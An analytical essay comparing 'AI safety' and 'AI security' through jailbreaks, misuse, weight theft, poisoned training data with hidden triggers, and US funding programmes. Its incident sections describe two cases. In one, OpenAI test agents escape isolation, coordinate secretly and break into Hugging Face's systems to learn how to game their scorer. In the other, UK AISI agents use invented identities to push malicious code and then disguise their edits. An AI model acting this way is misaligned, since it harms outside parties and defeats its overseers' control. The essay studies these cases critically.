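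NIST maintains a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. Its 2025 edition sorts them partly by the attacker's goal, such as making a system unavailable, corrupting its output or extracting private information. For models that generate text and images, it adds the goal of getting round the owner's restrictions on harmful use. The security vocabulary was therefore expanding into misuse, which safety researchers already considered part of their field.

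In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre led a group of national agencies in publishing guidelines on how to design, develop, deploy and operate AI systems securely. The British government used "safety" for its new institute and "secure" for its advice to software developers in the same month, and few people seem to have found this confusing.

### The habits of people who expect an opponent

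Security researchers share some working habits, and these probably separate them from safety researchers more than any definition does.

Security researchers begin by stating a threat model, which describes the attacker they have in mind. Lin and colleagues divide the problem into an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to harm or misuse it, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. For a malware detector, the asset might be the office network it protects, the adversary might be a criminal gang, and the vulnerability might be the detector's tendency to classify files as safe if they resemble a popular game. A threat model should also specify the attacker's access. Someone who has the model's weights can calculate which changes will do the most damage, while someone who can only send inputs and read the outputs has to find them by trial and error.

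In research on images, the threat model is often a formula. The attacker starts with an image $x$ and may submit any altered image $x'$ that satisfies

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The left side is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the limit on that change. If $\varepsilon$ is small, a person will see the same picture. The limit also makes results easy to compare, since two teams that use the same one are testing against the same attacker.

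Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying too much on this kind of limit. A person who wants to get a copyrighted picture past a detector can rotate it, which changes nearly every pixel by more than any reasonable $\varepsilon$. Malware also only has to get past a detector, and need not be almost identical to a harmless program. A defence that does very well against attacks within the limit can therefore do badly against real attackers.

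The next habit is to test each defence with an attack designed for it, known as an adaptive attack. Suppose a team builds a second network to detect and block adversarial images, and it catches 99% of a collection of old attacks. A security researcher would not be impressed, because those attacks were not designed to fool the detector. The proper test is to tell the attacker how the detector works and let them look for an image that fools both networks at once. If they find one, the 99% result is a poor guide to how well the defence would work once people knew about it.

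Researchers usually regard a defence as broken once an adaptive attack succeeds against it. Qi and colleagues list six papers, published between 2016 and 2022, in which adaptive attacks broke defences or greatly reduced confidence in them. The standard is harsh, but it has kept security researchers alert to the recurring mistake of testing a defence only against attackers who have never seen it.

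A workshop on "Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems" at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, noted that the two communities had different perspectives and called for them to collaborate.

### Which word contains the other

By 2023 "safety" and "security" each covered so much that people began to argue about which was the larger category. Qi and colleagues collect several positions. Thacker (2023), writing from the security side, treats AI safety as a part of AI security. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, treat security as a part of safety in their agenda. Khlaaf (2023) rejects both arrangements and distinguishes between alignment, system safety and security.

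Roytburg and Miller offer a historical version of the claim that safety came first, describing AI security as a related field that adapts the concerns of AI safety to present-day systems. The dates don't fit this account very well. Evasion attacks were in the research literature by 2013, three years before Amodei and colleagues set out their technical agenda, and spammers had been using a crude form of them even earlier. More accurately, the two fields grew up separately, and each later encountered the other's problems in its own work.

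The British institute's new name means something different under each usage. In Thacker's usage, an "AI Security Institute" could do everything an "AI Safety Institute" did and more. In Hendrycks's usage, the new name covers only part of the field that the old one covered. In Khlaaf's usage, it refers to a different subject. People who agree on every fact about the institute's work can therefore still disagree about whether its name became narrower.

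A separate group of critics wants to widen "safety" to include the society around the machine. The 2016 paper sorts accidents by where in the technical process something went wrong. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe matched three of its problems with real cases and looked for what the technical descriptions had missed. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the first International AI Safety Report, goes further and argues that AI researchers mistake safety for the reliability of a model. It holds that designers can build safety only into a whole system, including the people and institutions involved, and that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms.

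In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a model that summarises patients' notes and gets 99 in 100 right. The managers then dismiss the staff who used to read the full notes, and the remaining errors harm patients, although the model works as its makers promised. An engineer who studies models would see the error rate as the safety problem, while Raji and Dobbe's side would see the problem as the decision to remove the people who would have caught the errors. Their view is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's view of aircraft software.

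*AI Safety* (2024), a critique of the term's popularity with governments, argues that "safe" suggests nothing visibly bad happens. It warns that if nobody has to make an AI system's workings public, a system that slowly harms a whole population could pass as safe because no one can point to the harm. It also notes that two working groups connected with the US AI Safety Institute were titled "red-teaming" (testing a system by attacking it) and "safety & security". The institute's structure therefore already covered deliberate attacks, although its name mentioned only safety.

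These disagreements reached the US government in a panel convened by the National AI Advisory Committee, a body of outside experts. According to Qi and colleagues, who cite a 2024 article by Albergotti, the panel argued heatedly over what the US AI Safety Institute should cover. Some participants worried about expanded definitions of AI safety, while others replied that the institute could not meet its safety objectives without a wider scope. Qi and colleagues treat the place of security as a further ambiguity, so their account does not describe a simple contest between safety and security. The panel shows that people were disputing what "safety" meant at the institute well before the word was removed from its name.

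### What people have counted

Qi and colleagues found that Meta's 2023 paper introducing its Llama 2 language model used "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. None of the five referred to AI security. They found the same imbalance in technical reports from OpenAI and Google, and concluded that developers' safety discussions often marginalize security thinking.

The count is good evidence of Meta's vocabulary but weaker evidence of its work, because a company that tests its model against hostile users may well report the results under "safety". To find out how often Meta does this, someone would have to read the 299 passages and note which ones involve an adversary.

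Roytburg and Miller's study is much larger, but it compares safety with ethics. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, selected those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of the links between co-authors joined people in the same category.

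No one seems to have made a comparable count for safety and security, and the keywords used in this one suggest why it would be difficult. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in material that a model will read. Qi and colleagues class both as attacks on a system's integrity, which makes them security problems. Roytburg and Miller list "data privacy" under ethics. A security researcher who published one paper on jailbreaks and another on extracting personal data from a model could therefore count as both a safety researcher and an ethicist.

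One of the twelve conferences is called Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. Roytburg and Miller group it with the venues for ethics and safety, and 112 of its 130 papers passed their filters. But they instructed the language model to exclude papers about protecting systems from "traditional cybersecurity threats". Their count therefore includes some security research under another name and leaves some out.

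Keyword searches also pick up many irrelevant papers. When Roytburg and Miller tested their safety keywords on papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords wrongly accepted 41.3% of the papers they should have rejected. They therefore added the language model, which removed nearly half of the papers the keywords had let through. A search for "security" would probably do no better, since the word also appears in papers on food supplies, pensions and airports.

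## Cases that fall under both words: jailbreaks, misuse and agents that attack systems

Some researchers classify jailbreaks as a safety problem and others as a security problem, and the same is true of several other things that go wrong with AI. Engineers' three criteria (intent, the direction of harm, and average-case or worst-case reasoning) often lead to different labels for the same case. The choice of label can affect who is held responsible for the harm, which tests people run and how much they publish.

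### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb, and a user finds a wording that makes it answer. Under the intent criterion, this is a security matter if the user meant to defeat the safeguard. It is also a security matter under worst-case reasoning, since one working prompt is enough. Judged by the direction of harm, the case can fall under both words, as a hacked car does. The safeguard's failure is a security matter, and it also becomes a safety matter if the answer then helps someone hurt people.

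Qi and colleagues describe a dispute over whether jailbreaks matter. Critics say that a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb are naive and impractical, so they put nobody in more danger than before. Security researchers can reply that the safeguard is a critical property of the system, and that breaking it is a failure even if the model's answer is useless. On this view, they can study attacks and safeguards without asking how dangerous the model's answers are. Qi and colleagues think this approach will be useful because broken safeguards are likely to cause more harm as models become more powerful.

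The critics' claim was about the models of the time, and it is less convincing now. The anthrax instructions that UK AISI's staff extracted are harder to dismiss, although a list of steps doesn't prove that an amateur could follow them. But a prompt that makes a chatbot swear and one that gets its help with a nerve agent both break a safeguard, and the security reply doesn't help a developer with only ten engineers decide which to repair first.

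The two sides therefore need different tests. A developer can test whether the answer is dangerous by asking a chemist how much it would help a beginner, and test how strong the safeguard is by measuring how long a skilled attacker needs to get any forbidden answer. A safeguard that attackers get past quickly may still be worth having, as a text watermark may be. Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Hendrycks and Dietterich that a defence for image classifiers still gave substantial protection against ordinary image corruption after attackers had bypassed it.

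Security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the system's owner and publish once the owner has fixed it. This practice fits jailbreaks poorly. Lin and colleagues warn that a patch may open a new and subtler way around the safeguards, so there may never be a safe time to publish.

### A working model in the wrong hands

A fraudster can misuse a chatbot without the chatbot malfunctioning or anyone breaking into a system, for example by having it write a polite letter from a bank about a blocked account. A bank clerk might make the same request for a legitimate reason.

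The intent criterion gives an odd result here, at least in Lin and colleagues' version. The fraudster behind the bank letter intends the harm, which rules out their "safety", but has not attacked the system, which rules out their "security". They count misuse as a safety problem when, for example, a user relies on a chatbot's wrong medical advice, and as a security problem when an attacker forces a chatbot past its filters. The victim of the bank letter needs security against misuse because there is an adversary, but the asset at risk is the victim's savings rather than the AI system, and the vulnerability is the victim's trust in a familiar letterhead.

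By the direction of harm, the case belongs to safety, because the system's output harms someone outside it. The way of reasoning depends on the crime. Banks can count losses from fraud and try to lower the average, but a single success with a biological weapon could be intolerable, so a low average would offer little reassurance.

A penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into a system, would find nothing wrong with this chatbot. For weapons, the useful test is how much the model adds to what a person could do without it. For fraud, the developer would do better to monitor accounts than to refuse to write letters, because the clerk needs letters too. The fraudster bears most of the blame, but the developer may share it if one account asked for 4,000 letters from 30 different banks and nobody checked. A full report on which model helps most with each stage of making a weapon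 would interest people who want to build one, so an institute has good reason to share such results only with selected agencies and companies.

### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights is a security problem by all three criteria. The thief acts on purpose, the harm is done to the system from outside, and the owner has to plan for the best thief rather than the average one. The thief may not even need to break in. Lin and colleagues also include model extraction under security. In this attack, someone reconstructs a proprietary model, typically by sending it many questions and training a copy on the answers.

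But the agreement covers only the theft. If a criminal gang later uses the copy to plan an attack on a water company, the gang is misusing a working model. Had the developer published the same weights for anyone to download, the gang could have done the same thing without stealing anything, and there would have been no security failure. So "security" here describes how the gang got the model, while the danger depends on what the model can do.

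A developer therefore has to use its security tests and its model evaluations to inform each other. The security team can find out how hard the weights are to steal, but only an evaluation of the model's capabilities shows how much effort to put into protecting them. The developer can publish those capabilities in some detail, but a detailed account of its security measures would mainly help thieves.

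### Poisoned training data

An attacker posts web pages that a developer later collects as training data. Training on these pages makes a coding assistant recommend faulty software whenever a request contains an unusual phrase. The assistant passes its tests, and a year later the attacker uses the phrase against a company.

The case again starts as a security matter under the direction-of-harm criterion, when the data is corrupted, and becomes a safety matter later, when the model harms someone. Under the intent criterion, it is a security matter only if someone knows that the pages were a trap. A model can learn the same fault from a careless tutorial, and an engineer looking at the faulty recommendation may be unable to find out what a stranger intended by a web page a year earlier.

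Testing is where the label makes the most difference. Suppose that the phrase occurs in one in a billion ordinary requests. A developer who tries 100,000 requests chosen at random has about a 0.01% chance of meeting it:

$$100{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.0001$$

If an accidental fault hardly ever appeared in testing, that would be reassuring, since hardly any customer would meet it either. But an attacker who knows the trigger phrase can cause the fault at will, so a developer who suspects poisoning needs to search for triggers deliberately and keep records of where the data came from. The developer also has to be more careful about when to publish. Announcing an accidental fault quickly helps everyone who used the same data, but announcing a trigger before anyone has repaired the models gives it to other attackers.

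### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. On 26 August, OpenAI published a summary of the incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident from outside OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI agents, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

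The agents were taking a test named ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way.

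OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of the processes that handle the company's datasets, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

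Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about the program that would score their work. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's systems about how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had. This is reward hacking, as in Amodei and colleagues' example of the cleaning robot, but here the agents attacked a real company's systems.

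OpenAI traces the habit partly to broken training tasks, which sometimes rewarded agents that cheated or probed their surroundings. This reinforced the behaviour, a little as poisoned data would, although no attacker was involved.

The direction of harm depends on whose system one starts from. The incident was a safety failure for OpenAI, whose system harmed its surroundings, and a security breach for Hugging Face, whose system was harmed from outside. Hugging Face disclosed it as a security breach on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026), but the company had to replace its stolen credentials regardless of the agent's intent.

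Worst-case reasoning applies to both companies. A sandbox (an isolated computer where a developer lets a model act) may contain millions of ordinary programs and still fail to contain an agent that keeps looking for a way out. OpenAI now advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated cyber-attack needs continuous human direction.

The label may have mattered before the attack too. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident. Its staff closed the known routes, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

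That was a sensible security repair, but it did not explain why the agents had tried to get out, and they went back to a test full of impossible tasks. OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident did not know how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI doesn't attribute this to the word "security", and unclear rules about who should raise the alarm would explain it equally well.

OpenAI (2026) filed its first public notice, on 21 July, under "Security" and called the event a "security incident". The August report has chapters on both "Lessons for Security" and "Lessons for Alignment". The security chapter recommends several independent barriers, so that one failure does not let an attacker through. The alignment chapter covers cheating, persistence and communication between agents. OpenAI's plans include training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible.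 OpenAI also locked away the research model's weights, which companies normally do to prevent theft.

The inquiries followed the same division. CrowdStrike, a cyber security company, helped OpenAI check its findings about the intrusion, while Wijk and colleagues studied what the agents did and why. Their terms excluded the extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training. The last exclusion is the most serious. The Decoder reports that METR itself wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and the public has only OpenAI's account on that question.

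The independent findings have other limits. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. They acknowledge that the same model had taken part in the attack and that they could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove confidential information from their report, and it removed some details of how the research model was trained and used.

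### The British runs of 25 to 28 July

UK AISI had a similar incident within two weeks. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The institute tested seven models in 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters developers use to block dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with the models.

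In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, spread over nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor basis for a failure rate because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and because the runs were not independent. Later agents found and reused accounts and materials that an earlier one had left behind.

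In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

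These agents targeted people outside the institute. The institute had given them internet access, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not break out of their sandbox, and they did not break into the institute's own systems.

UK AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look impossible to complete within the permitted scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The institute had not told them to leave real people alone, because it thought models with alignment training didn't need such instructions. It had relied on the models' good behaviour as a security measure, and now says that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

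Responsibility is more spread out here than in OpenAI's case. Anthropic and OpenAI made the models, the British government ran them with the filters off, and the targets were on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. The institute accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. It told GitHub before publishing, as a security researcher would, and is examining the incident from both a cyber security and an alignment perspective.

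### Whether a model can intend an attack

Classifying either incident by intent requires deciding whether a model's aims count as intent. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior". The term fits a system that fulfills a request in a way the requester would have forbidden, which is not simply an accident or an attack.

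Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents often recognised in their written reasoning that they were exceeding their task. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents declined to join, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the peak of the attack took part. UK AISI, by contrast, does not know when its agents recognised that they were acting in the real world, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional test.

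OpenAI says that its models had no malicious intent, but that doesn't rule out an intent to break in. A burglar may break into a house to get money for rent, without any malice towards the householder.

If a model's aims do count, OpenAI's agents carried out an attack, and so did the British ones if they knew what they were doing. Both incidents then belong to security, and the developer should treat its own model rather like a dishonest employee with access to the building. Much of alignment research would also move to security, including work on "misaligned objectives", which Lin and colleagues place under safety. This definition would need a threshold for which aims make an action an attack. The cleaning robot that switches off its camera to avoid seeing a mess also has an aim, but hardly anyone would call that an attack. One possible threshold is whether the system recognises that an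 action is forbidden, as OpenAI's agents often did.

If a model's aims do not count, both incidents were accidents and belong to safety in the narrow sense. The people who built and ran the agents are then responsible, and they cannot blame a malicious user, as they might after a jailbreak. On this view, Hugging Face was broken into without an attacker, but its engineers still need defences designed to stop attackers, because an agent can search for passwords and try again when it fails. In the example of Alice's message to Bob, the agent is like noise that can recalculate the checksum, so Alice needs an authentication code even though there is no Eve.

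## Who funded work called safety and work called security

A funding agency has to tell applicants which projects it will consider, so it can't leave hard cases unclassified as a researcher can. Two American programmes distinguished safety from security in the same way, but one funded safety work and the other funded security work. Qi and colleagues cite them as a sign that grant-makers, too, treat safety and security as different objectives.

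### Two calls with opposite exclusions

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the US government agency that funds much of the country's university research. In February 2023, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* invited proposals for making systems that learn from data safe in conditions nobody had tested them in. NSF ended its list of the kinds of project it would turn down by stating that "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope".

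The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the Pentagon, had issued its own call four years earlier, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019). It asked for defences against people who manipulate a system's inputs to make it go wrong. It excluded "general noise robustness", the ability to cope with ordinary disturbances, because an input too improbable to worry about under most models of noise "may be reliably produced by an attacker".

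| | NSF's programme | DARPA's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | February 2023 | February 2019 |
| Paid for | safety in unforeseen conditions | defences against deliberate deception |
| Ruled out | securing systems against adversaries | robustness to ordinary noise |
| Budget in the call | $20 million over two years | none stated |
| Size of one award | up to $1.5 million | not fixed in advance |
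| Length | up to four years | four years |
| Applicants | American universities and non-profits | companies as well |
| Funders | NSF, Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures | the Pentagon |

NSF expected to make about nine awards a year. At each of two deadlines, it would fund up to five projects of at most $800,000 and up to four of at most $1.5 million, for a maximum of $10 million per deadline. Its partners in the programme were the Good Ventures foundation and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker long interested in the risks of advanced AI. The partners' employees could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid. The call has one budget for all three funders, so it is unclear how much of the $20 million was public money.

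NSF's programme resembles the research agenda that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. The programme covers extreme events, monitoring for strange behaviour and examining a model's internal logic, and it lists "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures to prevent. Unlike the 2021 agenda, it leaves out attackers.

Intent explains this dividing line better than the engineers' other two criteria do. The way of reasoning does not explain it, because NSF wanted pessimistic reasoning too. It asked applicants to establish safety in "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)" environments and warned that good results on a fixed set of tests offered only limited assurance.

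Some work still fell outside both calls. DARPA also excluded data theft, attacks on privacy and the ordinary cybersecurity of computers that run machine learning. A team that wanted to stop thieves from copying a model's weights would have needed other funding.

### One proposal under both calls

Suppose a university team wants to build a program that reads road signs. The team assumes that a vandal knows every detail of the program and can put one sticker on a sign. It plans to train the program on the most damaging stickers it can find, then prove mathematically that no sticker covering less than 5% of a sign can change how the program reads it.

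NSF asked for much of this. Applicants had to define safety precisely, state their assumptions about the environment and give rigorous evidence that the system met the definition. The team can do all of that, but its proposal is out of scope because it assumes the environment includes a vandal.

DARPA's call gave stickers on a street sign as an example of an attack it wanted defences against. DARPA required work on still images plus either audio or video, so the team would have to adjust its plan slightly, perhaps by adding dashboard camera video. DARPA also wanted defences against whole classes of attack, which a proof covering every small sticker would provide.

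DARPA would then measure the defence by accuracy, the share of answers the program gets right, in four situations:

- N is the accuracy when nobody attacks.
- P is the accuracy under attack with no defence.
- B is the accuracy under attack with an existing, standard defence.
- M is the accuracy under attack with the team's defence.

It combined these into two scores:

$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P} \qquad\qquad \text{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

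DFOM, the "defense figure of merit", is the share of the lost accuracy that the defence restores. DIBD, "defense improvement over baseline defense", is the accuracy the defence restores divided by the accuracy the standard defence restores. Suppose a model's accuracy is 90% normally, 10% under attack with no defence, 30% with the standard defence and 70% with a team's new defence. DFOM is then 60/80, or 0.75, and DIBD is 60/20, or 3. For images, DARPA's targets were a DFOM above 0.7 and a DIBD above 2 in the second of the programme's three phases, rising to above 0.95 and above 3 in the last. The team's defence would meet the second-phase targets but miss both of the final ones.

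This scoring is more lenient than the standards security researchers usually apply, since a program that restores most of its accuracy gets most of the credit. DARPA also barred the teams from inventing new attacks to advance their research, so they had to use published ones, although the evaluators could adapt these to each test.

Suppose the team attributes the patches on a sign to mud, snow and peeling paint instead of a vandal. NSF could fund this version, and DARPA would probably reject it as general noise robustness. But a proof that covers every small patch on a sign covers both mud and stickers, so the team could submit the same theorem to both agencies and change only its account of where the patches come from.

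The two projects would probably diverge later, because NSF's reviewers might ask how often mud forms the one pattern that fools the program, which DARPA's reviewers would not need to know.

### What the two programmes bought

NSF announced 11 awards worth $10.9 million. One went to Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, for work on power systems that must survive rare events. Another went to Harvard for theory about keeping generative AI within its intended behaviour. The University of Virginia won an award for a project that tests self-driving software in rare but realistic situations and then repairs it so that the failures do not recur. The project's title includes the phrase "Adversarial scenarios", but its summary mentions no attacker and describes only a computer searching for situations that cause failures.

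DARPA's awards were larger. UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks* describes a University of Maryland project whose researchers wanted to prove mathematically that certain attacks could not get through their defences. NSF also favoured this sort of aim. The Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago received $3,088,765 for work between December 2019 and February 2024, according to the contracts database HigherGov. Intel led a team with Georgia Tech under a four-year agreement that it described only as "multimillion-dollar".

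The two awards with published figures are each about twice NSF's maximum. This is weak evidence that the government valued security more highly, because DARPA ran its programme more like a purchase, with monthly financial reports, quarterly technical reports and regular tests, and expected working software. The results included a test platform and a toolbox, which DARPA's *GARD* offers free to other researchers.

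For fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024), NSF planned to spend $10 million on its programme. The Pentagon asked Congress for the same amount for GARD, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). It requested nothing for the following year because GARD was finishing, and some of the tools went to the Pentagon's office for digital technology and AI.

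### How far the line held

The people who drew this line did not always keep to it. DARPA's 2019 press release introducing GARD, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence*, describes a self-driving car that mistakes an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign, and calls such attacks an "acute safety challenge". Hava Siegelmann, who managed the programme, said that machine learning had to be "safe and incapable of being deceived". To an applicant who read only the press release, GARD would have looked like a safety programme.

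NSF paid for security research outside the 2023 programme. Its grant *Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* is for protecting trial-and-error learning in vehicles from attack. The title contains both words, and the summary presents better security as a way to make transport safer. Another grant, *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, provided $250,000 for a workshop at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The exclusion in the 2023 call may therefore have been a division of labour inside the agency, but it was still an obstacle for anyone who wanted a share of that $20 million.

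Germany's agency for innovation in cybersecurity put both aims into one programme. A week after NSF's call, it published its own for "Robust and Secure Machine Learning" (Cyberagentur, 2023), which sought both reliability and protection against manipulation. The five-year programme was the agency's largest on the security of AI. Funders could therefore combine the two aims, and the American split was a choice.

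Counting only programmes labelled "safety" or "security" misses some much larger sums. DARPA said it had invested more than $2 billion in its AI Next campaign since 2018, according to DefenseScoop. The White House asked for an additional $310 million in fiscal 2025 for DARPA's AI Forward initiative, to develop "trustworthy technology". Its description of "trustworthy" included operating reliably, behaving appropriately with people and meeting national security needs.

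### The institutes' budgets

In May 2026, The Indian Express reported that the British government had backed UK AISI with £360 million (about $480 million), while its American counterpart, CAISI, was to receive about $10 million "this year". Taken at face value, the British institute had 48 times as much money.

But the American figure covers one year, and the British one has no stated period. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published two months later, puts UK AISI's funding at "almost six times" CAISI's. If that compares annual budgets and CAISI's is $10 million, UK AISI receives a little under $60 million a year, or about £45 million. At that rate £360 million would last eight years, and the institute was less than three years old. The £360 million therefore probably includes money promised for future years, though the two outlets may have used different budgets, so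 six to one is the safer ratio.

Official documents support the American figure. Federal Budget IQ, which follows the US budget, quotes the congressional text for fiscal 2026, which allows "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI and sets aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research. Slides that NIST's budget office presented in June give a slightly higher starting figure of $11.0 million (NIST, 2026).

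CAISI's funding did not change in the first full fiscal year after the renaming. The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026 and the same amount in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its name included the word "safety" for nearly all of those two earlier years.

The administration's next budget request, for fiscal 2027, proposed raising CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million while cutting NIST's total from $1,847 million to $854 million. Much of that cut comes from removing local projects that Congress had added to the 2026 budget, but even without counting them NIST would lose 28%. NIST wanted CAISI's increase to speed up American innovation and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and to pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats and of Chinese models. Under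 its old name, the institute could still have requested money for the cyber and weapons tests, but it would have had more trouble justifying a request for money to promote market dominance.

The name, the purposes and the models all changed between the two budgets, so the increase cannot be attributed to the name. Nor did the word "security" guarantee more funding. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026) reports that the same request would cut about $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA defends civilian networks in general, so this is not a cut to AI security research, but it is more than forty times the increase proposed for CAISI.

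Members of Congress also wanted to spend more on CAISI, and they used more than one term for its work. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the centre permanently in law. Roll Call reported the vote under the headline *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), although "security" is not in the centre's name. The bill would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know what the centre would need.

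A month later, he told a hearing that the true figure would be closer to $100 million. He cited the attack on Hugging Face, which the public had learned that week was OpenAI's doing, and called it a "loss of control at OpenAI". Safety researchers had worried about this kind of failure for years, and he was using it to seek money for a body that no longer had "safety" in its name.

Congress had not yet funded any of this. An authorisation permits spending, but a separate appropriations act has to provide the funds. Congress had passed no regular spending bill when fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis cited in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*. The bill that covers NIST was still a draft when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) printed it on 12 November.

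### Whether the two fields compete for one pot

Adding up the published figures would not show whether each pound or dollar for AI security is one less for AI safety, as people sometimes assume, because the figures measure different things. NSF's $20 million is a plan for two years of grants, the Pentagon's $10 million is a request for one year of one programme, and UK AISI's £360 million mostly supports an organisation that does its own research. Even the value of a single grant can change, as the Chicago award did when it grew from $174,000 at the start to $3,088,765 by the end because DARPA committed the money in stages.

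The NSF and DARPA programmes seem to have had separate budgets. They belonged to different agencies, and philanthropies helped fund one of them. Rejecting an application to NSF did not free money for DARPA. Each programme ran for roughly its planned length, so there is no sign that the government closed one to pay for the other.

NSF allowed each investigator to join only one proposal per deadline, and those proposals competed for about nine places. Because of the exclusion, safety researchers were competing with each other. A strict definition protects researchers who fit it from outside competition, which is a good reason to care about the wording of a call even if the national total never changes.

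Safety and security work are more likely to compete for the same money at CAISI. Its staff have to cover everything from cyber-attacks to foreign models with about $10 million, so an evaluator who spends a month on a Chinese model has a month less for studying how models escape their makers' control. However, the published budgets do not divide the money by subject, so they don't show whether one kind of work grew by taking money from the other. The 2027 request gives some evidence against a direct trade-off. NIST planned to protect both AI and "Cybersecurity & Privacy" while its laboratory budget fell by $115 million, so the cuts were meant to fall on other fields.

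The institutes also compete for staff, mainly with AI companies. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Obernolte's hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and some of its staff gave up packages worth millions to join. A larger grant to one research community would not do much to help the institutes compete for staff.

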